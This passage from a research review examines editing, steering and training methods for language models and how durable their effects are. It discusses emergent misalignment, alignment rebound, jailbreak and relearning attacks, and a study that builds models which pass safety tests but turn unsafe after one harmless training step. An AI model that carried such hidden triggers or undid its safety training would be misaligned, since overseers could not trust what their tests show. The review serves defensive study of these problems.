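Here v̂ is the steering vector for that block, scaled to length one, so the edit moves the component's output only along the direction of the behaviour. The vector k̂ᵢ is Wᵢᵀv, also scaled to length one. It makes the edit respond most to the inputs for which the component already affects the behaviour. The size of the edit depends on gᵢ, the cosine similarity between v and the component's average output:

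λᵢ = sign(gᵢ) · max(|gᵢ| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

where ρ limits the total amount of editing and α controls how many components stay as they were. With ρ = 0.3 and α = 0.5, a component with gᵢ = 0.3 gets λᵢ = 1, and one that works against the behaviour with gᵢ = −0.225 gets −0.5. Anything between −0.15 and 0.15 doesn't change. No training is involved, and the edited model runs exactly like the original.

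Sun and colleagues tested refusals using harmful requests disguised with two kinds of jailbreak (text designed to get past a model's safeguards). They measured any loss of general ability by average accuracy on maths, programming and common-sense questions. All figures are percentages, before and after editing.

| Model | Refuses disguised harmful requests | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
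| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 49.9 → 88.2 | 35.5 → 28.0 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 66.6 → 97.0 | 51.8 → 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.9 → 98.2 | 76.6 → 76.0 |

The edit hardly reduced the Qwen model's performance, but it lowered the largest Llama's score on school maths from 48.3% to 26.9%. It was fairly selective, though. It raised the smaller Llama's refusal rate on a set of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests from 60.1% to 66.4%. Ordinary steering that caused about as many needless refusals made the model refuse only 60.5% of the harmful requests.

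AlphaEdit, adapted to the same task, raised the refusal rate from 49.9% to 50.3%. Sun and colleagues conclude that its constraint for protecting other inputs is too strict for editing behaviour. But they applied it to only one MLP block, and with their own method they found that refusals depended mainly on a few attention heads. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the constraint or the choice of location limited AlphaEdit's effect.

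Truthfulness also depended mainly on a few attention heads, but to shorten a model's reasoning, the method had to change MLP neurons across many layers. Evidently only some behaviours are concentrated in a small part of the network, so success with refusals is weak evidence that a developer can change another behaviour.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure, more or less the reverse of the secure-code edits. Some of the models then gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), it occurs across different model families and sizes, and training a single rank-one adapter is enough to cause it.

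Researchers disagree about why narrow training on bad behaviour causes broad misalignment. One theory is that a model learns to imitate many characters in pre-training, and that the narrow training strengthens a villainous one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides strong evidence for this. The researchers identified a small set of directions in the hidden states and removed them throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, and the answers became more coherent. Adding the same directions to an untouched model produced broad misalignment. But removing them from the weight gradient instead of the hidden states changed nothing. This is a concern for editing methods, which mostly try to prevent side effects by restricting the weight update.

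Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task without the broad effect. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and left the model better aligned elsewhere. The damage varied across test questions, and the original model's hidden states for a question helped to predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it. A developer might use these predictions to choose what to check.

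The reported rates need some caution. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the effect but found that seemingly minor properties of the training data could make a large difference. In its first experiments, a few good examples appeared to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but this was mostly an artefact of answer length in the two datasets. The measured rate can also change substantially when a different model judges the same answers. The spread from narrow training to broad behaviour seems real, but nobody can yet predict how much of it a given dataset will cause.

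### Training that stays too narrow

The opposite failure is also common. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models on cases resembling a test of misbehaviour. Scores on that test improved, but separate audits showed no improvement. Training the models to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked much better, and cut the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also reduced misbehaviour, though less completely.

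As recently as December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts.

Both failures may occur because many different lessons fit the same examples. A model trained to behave well in test-like dilemmas could become better behaved, or it could learn to recognise that kind of dilemma. A model trained on insecure code could learn to write bad code, or to be an assistant that harms its users. The developer chooses the examples, but the model's earlier training largely determines which lesson it draws from them. This would also explain why including the reasons for good behaviour helps, since they rule out some of the wrong lessons.

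### Why trained behaviour wears off

Even a behaviour that spreads as intended may not last. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to pull them back towards their pre-trained behaviour.

Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so better prediction means better compression. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most space by favouring its largest dataset. Let |D₁| be the size of the pre-training data and |D₂| the much smaller size of the alignment data. When a little new data arrives, the model compresses both older sets less well, and

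rate of loss on D₂ ≈ (|D₁| / |D₂|) × rate of loss on D₁

up to a constant factor. If the pre-training data is 10,000 times larger, the alignment behaviour should wear away roughly 10,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, of which the weaker stretches further.

The theorem depends on an assumption about how probability is distributed within each dataset, which the paper identifies as its main theoretical weakness. An arguably more serious gap is that the theorem describes a model fitted to all the datasets together. In practice, fine-tuning comes last and normally doesn't return to the pre-training data, so the size of that data can't influence fine-tuning in the way the formula implies.

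The experiments test two predictions. The first is that returning a model to an earlier stage of fine-tuning is easier than moving it to a later one. Ji and colleagues saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones, and later versions on the outputs of earlier ones. Training backwards gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. However, some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the two directions use different target texts, so one set of texts may just be easier to predict.

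The second prediction, rebound, has better support. Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but lost their safety faster and ended up less safe. The same happened with positive and negative film reviews. Rebound was stronger in larger models and in those with more pre-training. Because of the cost, they did not test elasticity over the whole course of pre-training and alignment.

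Later work suggests that the pull is not specifically towards pre-trained behaviour. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that misaligned models rebound as well. After training on bad data, a few steps on harmless data removed most of the misbehaviour (though differences in answer length could have contributed here too). They derive a "rebound force", which in the simplest case is

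F = −p Σ aᵢ² + (1 − p) Σ bᵢ²

where p is the probability that the model's answer will be aligned, aᵢ is the probability of token i coming next if it will be, and bᵢ the same if it won't. A negative F pushes the model away from alignment. The sums are largest when the model nearly always uses the same few words. Suppose p is 0.9 and Σ bᵢ² is 0.2. A model that refuses in one stock phrase might have Σ aᵢ² = 0.5, which gives F = −0.43. If it refuses in many different ways, with Σ aᵢ² = 0.1, F is only −0.07.

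Experiments by Huang and colleagues fit this. They trained models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from a fixed template to a wide variety of styles. Models trained on more uniform answers lost their safety faster during later training, even when that training was unrelated to safety. The researchers did not measure the force, which is impractical in a large model. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, on models with up to 8 billion parameters.

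They also found an effect that elasticity doesn't explain. They trained a behaviour into a model, reversed it until the model scored about the same as at the start, and then trained it in again. The second round was faster than the first, and the speed-up was greater the longer the first round had lasted. This held for bad behaviour too, so a model that was misaligned and then realigned can look fully repaired but become misaligned again after only a few steps of bad training.

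The choice of fine-tuning examples also matters. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 of 15,000 harmless examples. When they chose the examples with the largest gradients, the success rate of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2.1% to 18.4%. With medium-gradient examples, it rose only to 5.8%. The large-gradient examples also moved the models closer to their pre-trained versions, as elasticity predicts. But many of these examples were questions with very short answers, unlike the wordy answers a chat model usually gives. Part of the apparent return to pre-training may therefore be a change in answer format that also undoes some of the safety training.

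### One more update

A tester who sees only a model's answers can't determine how the model will respond to its next update. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, using the fact that different weights can compute the same function.

A network with two weights shows how models with identical outputs can respond differently to the same training step. Let the output be w₂ · w₁ · x. One version has w₁ = w₂ = 1, and another has w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. Both return x for every input. Take one gradient step at x = 1, with a step size of 0.01 and an error signal of 1. Each weight falls by 0.01 times the value of the other. In the first version, both weights become 0.99, and the output becomes 0.98x. In the second, w₂ falls by 0.1 to zero, so the output is zero for every input.

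A large network's spare parameters leave room to choose what the model will do after an update. Bakman and colleagues show that for any forbidden answer and almost any update data, however harmless, there is a model that passes every test now but gives that answer after one update on the data. The number of such hidden answers a model can hold grows in proportion to its spare parameters.

They then trained real models to behave this way. Their version of Llama 3.2 3B responded safely to 95.4% of a set of harmful requests, but to only 8.5% after one training step on 32 ordinary instructions. Facts about invented authors that the model had apparently unlearned all came back. A step on maths problems did little damage, so the trigger depended somewhat on the kind of data.

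The theorem proves only that such models exist. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that ordinary training creates this fragility, and the unmodified Llama barely changed after the same step. The practical risk is greatest when a developer starts from weights that somebody else supplied. Developers can check their own edits with little effort by applying a few typical updates to a copy of the edited model and rerunning the behavioural tests.

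### Are values local?

The best reason to think that values could be edited locally is that some broad dispositions seem to depend on small parts of a network. Refusals depended mostly on a few attention heads, and a few directions in the hidden states were enough to produce or prevent general misalignment. If honesty had an equally compact basis, a developer could strengthen it directly, without guessing what a model would learn from a set of examples.

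A small change to the weights can have large effects on behaviour, as the rank-one adapters that cause emergent misalignment show. An edit is local if it leaves unrelated behaviour unchanged, but it is hard to define what counts as unrelated to a value. When an edit changes where a model places the Space Needle, almost every other question can serve as a control. An edit that makes a model more honest should change how it reviews a user's novel or reports that its own code failed a test, and people will disagree about whether it should still help to plan a surprise party. If an apparently unrelated answer changes, that could be damage or what the developer wanted. People disagree about the right ripple effects for some facts, and such disagreement is normal for values.

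Refusal of a defined class of requests is a more realistic target for editing than a value. A developer can write down what the model should refuse and what it should still answer, then measure the edit's effect on both, as in the Steer2Edit experiments. None of the experiments on values shows a local edit that changes a value consistently across situations unlike those used to make the edit. The closest result is in *Teaching Claude Why*, but it came from training on ethical advice, not from a local edit.

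## Does editability depend on a model's size or architecture?

Most of the editing experiments described so far used transformers with 1 to 8 billion parameters and a dense architecture, in which every weight takes part in processing every token. Deployed models are often far larger, and many have a different architecture. If editability changes with size or architecture, these results could be a poor guide to how editable deployed models are.

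Larger models could be easier or harder to edit. Their hidden states are longer, which may leave more room to change one fact without disturbing others (the idea behind intrinsic dimension). But they also store more facts connected to the edited one, and Cohen and colleagues found the worst ripple effects for well-connected subjects.

### Thirteen models from 1 to 123 billion parameters

In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from six families, using AlphaEdit for editing and ReLearn for unlearning. They chose one fact from each of four subjects. In biology, for example, they moved the discovery of the DNA double helix from 1953 to 1955. They generated up to 10,000 training examples about each fact at each of three levels. A broad ("root") question asks what the double helix is, an intermediate one asks how it changed molecular biology, and a specific ("leaf")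 one asks how it affected forensic science. After training on one level, each model answered four-choice questions about the changed fact and MMLU questions on unrelated subjects.

Luo and colleagues report that larger models needed more examples to change than smaller ones but preserved more of their other knowledge. Broad changes were harder to make than specific ones. They also conclude that editing spreads too far, altering related facts that should stay the same, and that unlearning doesn't spread far enough.

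The scores on the changed facts are too noisy to support most of this. Nearly all of them are multiples of 1/24, so each probably comes from only 24 questions. For a model that guesses among four options,

standard error = √(0.25 × 0.75 / 24) ≈ 8.8 percentage points

and on 97% of such tests it would score between 8% and 42%. Most of the published editing scores are in that range. Some of the higher ones mean even less. After ten examples at the broad level, Gemma 7B and Mistral Large both scored 58% on physics and 23% on unrelated questions, and matching pairs of scores like this recur across the badly damaged models. A likely explanation is that these models chose the same letter every time, which happened to be right for 14 of the 24 physics questions.

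The evidence on spreading has a different problem. Luo and colleagues define over-spreading and under-spreading by comparing a model's answers before and after the change, but they measure over-spreading from editing as 1 − accuracy on related questions, and under-spreading from unlearning as accuracy on related questions. A model that guessed throughout would therefore score 75% for over-spreading and 25% for under-spreading, even if neither method had changed anything. Open-ended answers give somewhat better evidence. For these, Luo and colleagues report over-spreading rates of 35% for editing and 15% for unlearning, and incomplete forgetting rates of 20% for editing and 35% for unlearning.

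Unlearning may have spread so little because it had little effect in the first place. Llama 3 8B scored 16.67% on the biology questions at every level and after every amount of unlearning, from 1 example to 10,000. ReLearn also trained the models on the new version of each fact, so in this experiment it was a second way of replacing facts. The results provide little evidence about removing hazardous knowledge.

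The best support for the claim about levels is a supplementary test with MEND, in which specific changes scored higher than broad ones in 19 of 20 comparisons, but all 20 involve the same four facts. The finding that facts about history are harder to change than facts about other subjects is based on one fact, the date of the Declaration of Independence.

The scores on unrelated questions are much more precise because MMLU has thousands of questions. These are the average scores after editing for eight of the models, in per cent, over all subjects and levels.

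| Model | 1 example | 10 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44 | 44 | 33 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59 | 58 | 25 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63 | 63 | 56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 54 | 54 | 52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 73 | 24 | 24 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 82 | 25 | 24 |

Within the Llama family, the two larger models held up better than the two smaller ones. But Qwen3 1.7B lost only about a point, while Mistral Large, the biggest model in the study, fell to guessing after ten examples. The model's family seems to matter more than its size. (The published scores for the Mistral models after editing are virtually identical to those after unlearning, so one set is probably a copying error, and it is unclear which method did the damage.)

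The claim that smaller models change faster is weaker. Averaged in the same way, Llama 3.2 1B scored 33% on the changed facts after one example and Llama 3.3 70B scored 18%. After ten examples, the 70B model had reached 38%, while the 1B model was still at 33%. The published scores begin after the first example, so the 1B model's early lead may have existed before any editing.

### Damage to general abilities

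The Pythia models allow a cleaner test of size because they were all trained on the same data in the same order. Li, Liu and colleagues (*Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, 2024) made a series of CounterFact edits to each of six Pythia models, then tested the models' general abilities. They conclude that ROME damages larger models more slowly and that MEMIT's damage doesn't depend on size. These are the MMLU scores, in per cent.

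| Parameters | Unedited | 10 ROME edits | 50 ROME edits | 100 MEMIT edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 24.4 | 0 | 0 | 24.7 |
| 410 million | 26.1 | 0 | 0 | 26.3 |
| 1 billion | 25.5 | 25.5 | 0.2 | 25.5 |
| 2.8 billion | 28.0 | 22.7 | 0.0 | 25.6 |
| 6.9 billion | 25.7 | 1.9 | 0 | 25.6 |
| 12 billion | 26.2 | 2.6 | 0 | 25.9 |

Even the unedited models were close to guessing, so the test could hardly detect lost knowledge. A score near zero means that a model had stopped giving usable answers. After ten ROME edits, the two mid-sized models did best and the two largest did nearly as badly as the smallest, so performance did not rise or fall steadily with size. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, all six models scored below 1%.

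MEMIT did no clear damage to models of any size tested, but size could still affect how well a model tolerates it. Finding out would require editing until some of the models broke. The MEMIT scores for the 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameter models are also identical on every test, which suggests another copying error.

Li and colleagues' results for other models suggest that size is a poor predictor of damage. After 1,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, still matched its original MMLU score, though that score was no better than guessing. Llama-2-7B scored zero after 500 edits. With PMET, a method related to MEMIT, Llama-2-7B fell only from 45.9% to 45.7% after 1,000 edits, while Mistral-7B, which is the same size, scored zero after 20.

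Post-training also affects editability, and in Mistral-7B the direction of the effect depended on the editing method. After 100 ROME edits, the raw model scored zero and the instruction-tuned version scored 18.8%. After 100 MEMIT edits, the raw model scored 24.6% and the tuned version scored zero.

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) tested locality instead. It made the usual CounterFact test harder by putting the edited statement before each question. For example, a model edited to say that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English reads that statement and then completes "The native language of Montesquieu is". The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model gave the true answer a higher probability than the edited one.

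| Model | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium (355 million) | 46 | 11 | not run |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 52 | 14 | 32 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 63 | 33 | 40 |

Larger models scored higher after editing, but they also scored higher before it, so dividing each edited score by the unedited one gives a fairer comparison. With ROME, the models kept 23%, 26% and 52% of their original scores, from smallest to largest, so GPT-J, the largest, seems to have an advantage. With MEMIT, the two larger models kept nearly the same share, 61% and 63%. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call their evidence on size preliminary, and GPT-J differs from the GPT-2 models in training data as well as size.

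### Reasoning from edited facts

Larger models generally reason better, so they might also make better use of a new fact. *Propagation and Pitfalls* (Hua, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested this with three versions of Tülu, an instruction-tuned relative of Llama. The test questions require comparing, sorting, counting or adding up facts. For example, to change the answer to "What is the largest city in British Columbia?", an edit would have to change the facts about Vancouver and a rival city enough to make the rival larger.

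They took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed the underlying facts and measured how often the model switched to the new correct answer. They changed the facts by fine-tuning a small add-on (QLoRA), by editing the weights with MEMIT, or by stating the new facts in the prompt. These are the results, in per cent, when the models reasoned step by step.

| Method | 7B | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
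| New facts in the prompt | 31.3 | 44.7 | 54.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 14.0 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| MEMIT | 2.8 | 5.5 | not run |

Fine-tuning worked no better on larger models, and MEMIT still worked poorly. (Hua and colleagues did not have enough GPU memory to run MEMIT on the largest model.) MEMIT also made the models incoherent. The share of cases in which the written reasoning supported the final answer fell from nearly 90% before editing to about 15% afterwards, for both sizes tested.

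Putting facts in the prompt beat fine-tuning by 17 points on the smallest model and 42 on the largest. For a developer choosing between methods, this widening gap may matter more than the flat scores. If the gap keeps widening, editing will become less attractive for factual updates as models grow, even if it gets no harder. The comparison across sizes is inexact because each model was tested on the questions it had originally answered correctly, and larger models started with more of them.

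### Editing models of 70 billion parameters or more

Large size does not by itself prevent editing. Yang and colleagues succeeded in making 100,000 edits to Qwen2.5-72B, and Slocum and colleagues succeeded in inserting false facts into Llama 3.3 70B, which also held up well in Luo and colleagues' tests.

When Sun and colleagues edited Llama-2 chat models to refuse more harmful requests, the 70B version lost 31% of its score on ordinary questions and the 7B version lost 21%. Part of this difference may reflect the 70B model's higher starting score, but these results don't show that large models are easier to edit.

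### Resistance to activation steering

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* that a large model sometimes recovers from steering while it is still being applied. They asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while adding a vector for an unrelated concept to the hidden states at every token. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities and steered it towards body positions. The answer began with standing, sitting and lying down. Then the model wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability.

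Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted in 7.4% of steered answers and improved on its first attempt in about half of those (3.8% of the total). The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, did this in fewer than 1% of answers. No model restarted in any of 7,892 answers without steering. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it went off topic raised its rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 14.8%.

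The restarts don't require the model to detect the steering, since reading off-topic text is enough to trigger them. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected course even more often, in 7% to 13.5% of cases. The researchers could not fully explain why the model then stayed on topic while the steering continued. On a relevance scale, steered text scored 8.7 on its own, 30.4 when it followed ordinary on-topic text, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The preceding on-topic text therefore accounts for only about half of the improvement.

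Steering shifts the hidden states whatever the prompt, whereas a weight editor such as ROME changes the output mainly for one subject. The steering vectors were also chosen to be irrelevant to the questions, so the text went visibly wrong. A successful edit produces an answer that fits the question, so the model has no obvious error to correct. The 3.8% therefore doesn't estimate how often large models would undo an edit, and the experiment doesn't test Ripa's suggestion that a model might infer that someone had edited it.

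The link with size is also uncertain. McKenzie and colleagues tested only one large model, and they say they can't separate the effects of scale, architecture and training. They steered Llama-3.3-70B about 41% of the way through its layers, and the other models between 48% and 62%. They also counted only corrections the model stated, so they would have missed a smaller model that drifted back to the subject without saying so. But they cite a 2025 study of Llama 2 models that also found steering less effective in larger ones.

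The result matters for developers who use steering as a safeguard, because the same recovery could weaken that safeguard. It is also a reason to test edits on complete answers, since later text can counteract an edit that is still active.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Architecture can affect editability even among dense transformers, as AlphaEdit's failures on Gemma-2 and Phi-3 showed. The architectural difference is much larger in mixture-of-experts models, where each layer has many smaller MLP blocks, called experts, instead of a single one, and a router picks a few of them for each token. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) lists GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-v4 and Qwen3.6 among the leading models with this design, so an editor that works only on dense models is of limited use.

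Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, explain why the usual editors don't transfer directly. The layer's output is

v = Σ gₙ Eₙ(u)

where u is the input, Eₙ(u) is the output of expert n, and gₙ is the weight that the router gives it (zero for experts it doesn't pick). Each expert has its own version of W_out and so its own memory of keys and values. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the router picks 8 of 128 experts for each token, and a fact may be spread over several of them.

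An editor has to decide how to divide a change between the experts in a mixture-of-experts layer. Suppose the router gives expert A a weight of 0.7 and expert B a weight of 0.3, and the edit needs to move the layer's output by r. If the editor changes only A, its output must move by r/0.7, or 1.43r. If rewording the question then shifts the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, the layer's output moves by only 0.57r, and the edit may fail. If the editor instead moves A's output by 1.21r and B's by 0.52r, the layer's output still moves by r for the original question, and it moves by 0.79r for the reworded one.

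MoEEdit updates one expert at a time, in random order, while holding the others fixed. This avoids calculating the best division for all 128 experts at once. Done directly, that calculation would require inverting a matrix 128 times as wide as for a single expert, which would take about two million times as long because inversion time grows with the cube of the width. But computation time is probably less of an obstacle than Gu and colleagues suggest, because for a batch of 100 edits, one can rearrange the same calculation so that it needs only a 100 by 100 matrix.

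A less obvious problem is that an edit in one layer changes the inputs to the routers in later layers, which may then pick different experts. Gu and colleagues measure this by comparing the sets of experts chosen before and after the edit:

routing similarity = experts in both sets / experts in either set

If one expert out of eight changes, the similarity is 7/9, or 0.78. A small edit can therefore send a token through weights unrelated to the edited fact, and dense models have no equivalent.

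To keep an edit from changing which experts later routers choose, MoEEdit applies AlphaEdit's projection separately to each expert. The edited layer's output then stays the same for a sample of protected prompts, so later routers receive the same inputs and make the same choices. Gu and colleagues report that MoEEdit beat editors adapted from dense models on CounterFact and ZsRE while keeping routing stable. As with AlphaEdit, the guarantee covers only the sampled prompts.

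Deleting one expert from an ordinary mixture-of-experts model is unlikely to remove unwanted knowledge, because the knowledge is spread over many experts. This kind of edit is more realistic if the developer adds an expert during training to hold that knowledge.

### State-space models

Mamba, the best-known state-space model, carries information forward in a fixed-size summary that it updates at each token, instead of using attention. Its layers also have no separate MLP block, so there is no obvious matrix for an editor such as ROME to change.

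Editing works in Mamba much as it does in transformers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) used causal tracing and found strong effects in the same places as Meng and colleagues did in GPT-2 XL, including the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Rank-one edits at particular places in the model inserted new facts. The paper concludes that Mamba and a transformer of similar size recall facts in similar ways, despite their different designs.

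Sutton and colleagues' single-prompt edits also worked in Mamba, and at least one kind of damage, representation shattering, occurred there too. An editor can therefore work without attention or a standard MLP block, but it needs a matrix whose output it can change for one subject without changing much else.

### What a fair comparison would need

Of the size comparisons, only the Pythia study held the training data fixed. Luo and colleagues used the same editor throughout, but their four Llama models came from three releases. The Mamba study compared models of similar size. For mixture-of-experts models, "similar size" is ambiguous. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, stores about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. A fair study would compare this model with dense models of both sizes.

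Using the same editor for every model can also be unfair if its settings suit some models better than others. Li and colleagues took their settings from a public toolkit, and a poor choice of layer for the two largest Pythia models could explain why those models did worse than the middle two. The editor's settings should get the same amount of tuning for each model, on facts that don't appear in the final test. The study should also include several editors, since size seemed to help ROME more than MEMIT.

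Researchers should edit only facts that every model answered correctly before editing, and should have the models write their own answers. They should score each edited model against its unedited version and keep adding edits until the models start to fail. The test also needs far more than 24 questions. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error around a score of 25% falls from about 17 percentage points to under 3.

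Much of this would take little work for dense transformers, because the Pythia models are public and share their training data. Comparing architectures would take more work, because someone would have to train dense, mixture-of-experts and state-space models on the same text.

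## Can models be trained so that parts can be removed later?

Every editor described so far works on an already trained model. A developer who also controls the training can prepare a model for later changes, either by making its weights easier to edit in general or by confining chosen knowledge to a part that can be removed without damaging the rest.

Sinitsin and colleagues tried the general approach in 2020, in the same paper that defined reliability and locality. Their method, Editable Training, rehearses editing while the network is still learning. In each training step, it picks an image and a random label, then runs a gradient-descent editor for up to ten steps to get edited weights θ̂. Training minimises

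L_base(θ) + c_edit · max(0, l_e(θ̂)) + c_loc · average over x of KL( p(y | x, θ) ‖ p(y | x, θ̂) )

The first term is the usual training loss. The second is zero if the trial edit worked, and the third measures how much the edit changed the network's predictions on other images. The constants c_edit and c_loc set how much the last two terms count. Each step of the editor is differentiable, so training can work backwards through the whole edit and adjust the original weights θ to make it go better. The trial edit doesn't stay in the network.

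Sinitsin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, with drawdown as the measure of damage.

| Training | Editor | Error before editing | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Best variant of gradient descent | 6.30% | 1.77% |
| Ordinary | The same, with a penalty for changing important weights | 6.30% | 1.24% |
| Editable, c_loc = 0.01 | Best variant of gradient descent | 6.31% | 0.86% |
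| Editable, c_loc = 0.1 | Best variant of gradient descent | 7.19% | 0.65% |

Editable Training halved the damage from an edit with almost no loss of accuracy. The stronger locality term was a poor tradeoff. It reduced drawdown by another 0.21 points per edit but added 0.88 points of error before any editing, so even if the damage from successive edits simply added up, it would take more than four edits to make up for the added error. The second row shows that a better editor can get about half of the improvement with no special training. Editable Training took about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, which would be hard to justify for a large language model.

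### Leaving the data out

If a developer already knows which capability is unwanted, the obvious remedy is never to teach it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well this works for hazardous biology by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. (This is a different O'Brien from the one who wrote *Deployment Corrections*.)

The researchers had a language model list key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set, and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. The stronger of their two filters removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. The weaker filter differed only in the final stage, where a small classifier checked the flagged documents and cleared about half of them. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

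The filtered models knew much less hazardous biology than the unfiltered one, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. More impressively, the filtered models still resisted relearning attacks after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, whereas attackers had usually undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly defeated a safeguard added after training but had no effect on the filtered models.

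Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, which is consistent with Ripa's example of the pasted document about mushrooms. Adding circuit breaking, a method based on representation rerouting, helped prevent this. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

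Filtering also depends on good labels, which are hard to get for trillions of words. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier is set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Loosening the filter would discard less harmless science but let the model learn from more hazardous text. And because filtering produces only the restricted model, a developer who wants to offer the full version to, say, a vaccine laboratory has to pay for a second training run.

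### Gradient routing

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposes training on all the data while controlling which weights each piece of text changes. The method multiplies parts of the gradient by zero (or another chosen number) depending on the example, so that text about viruses, for instance, changes only a group of weights set aside for it. After training, the developer deletes that group.

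Deleting part of a model can hurt the rest of it. In a test on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to a small part of the network. Deleting that part harmed predictions of ordinary web text at least as much as predictions of hazardous biology. Brief fine-tuning repaired most of the damage to ordinary text, but the model remained worse at the biology even after retraining on two examples of it.

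Shilov and colleagues' version, selective gradient masking, deals with this problem during training. It sets aside a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer as the removable part and sorts the training text into three groups.

| Training text | How the model processes it | Weights it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as hazardous | With all weights | The removable part only |
| Labelled as harmless | With the removable part switched off | Everything else |
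| Unlabelled | With all weights | All |

The labelled harmless text teaches the rest of the model to manage without the removable part, which the developer sets to zero after training.

Any hazardous document in the unlabelled text can update the whole model, but Cloud and colleagues found that the knowledge in such documents tends to end up in the removable part anyway, an effect they call absorption. Their explanation is that labelled examples first build features in the removable part that are useful for the whole subject. Those features then help to predict unlabelled text on the same subject, which leaves less error to correct, so the rest of the model tends to learn less about the subject.

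A small calculation shows how strong absorption could be. When a language model gives the correct next token a probability p, the training signal on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. Suppose the model would give a technical term a probability of only 0.1 without the removable part, but 0.9 with it. The removable part then cuts the signal from 0.9 to 0.1, so the shared weights get about a ninth as much training on the term. This reduction occurs only if the removable part is switched on when the model trains on unlabelled text. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues found no absorption in DEMix, an older design that uses only one module per layer at a time.

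Shilov and colleagues measured the leak with small models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) had no label. After removal, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

With filtering, the leakage is 100% by definition, because a model learns normally from any text the filter misses. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. That is encouraging, but Spanish is very easy to tell apart from English. Text about making a virus more dangerous has much more in common with ordinary virology than Spanish does with English, so absorption may be weaker.

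The direct evidence for the mechanism is also incomplete. Unlabelled Spanish text updated the removable part much more strongly than English text did. But both languages produced updates of similar size in the rest of the model, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size.

### What masking adds to filtering

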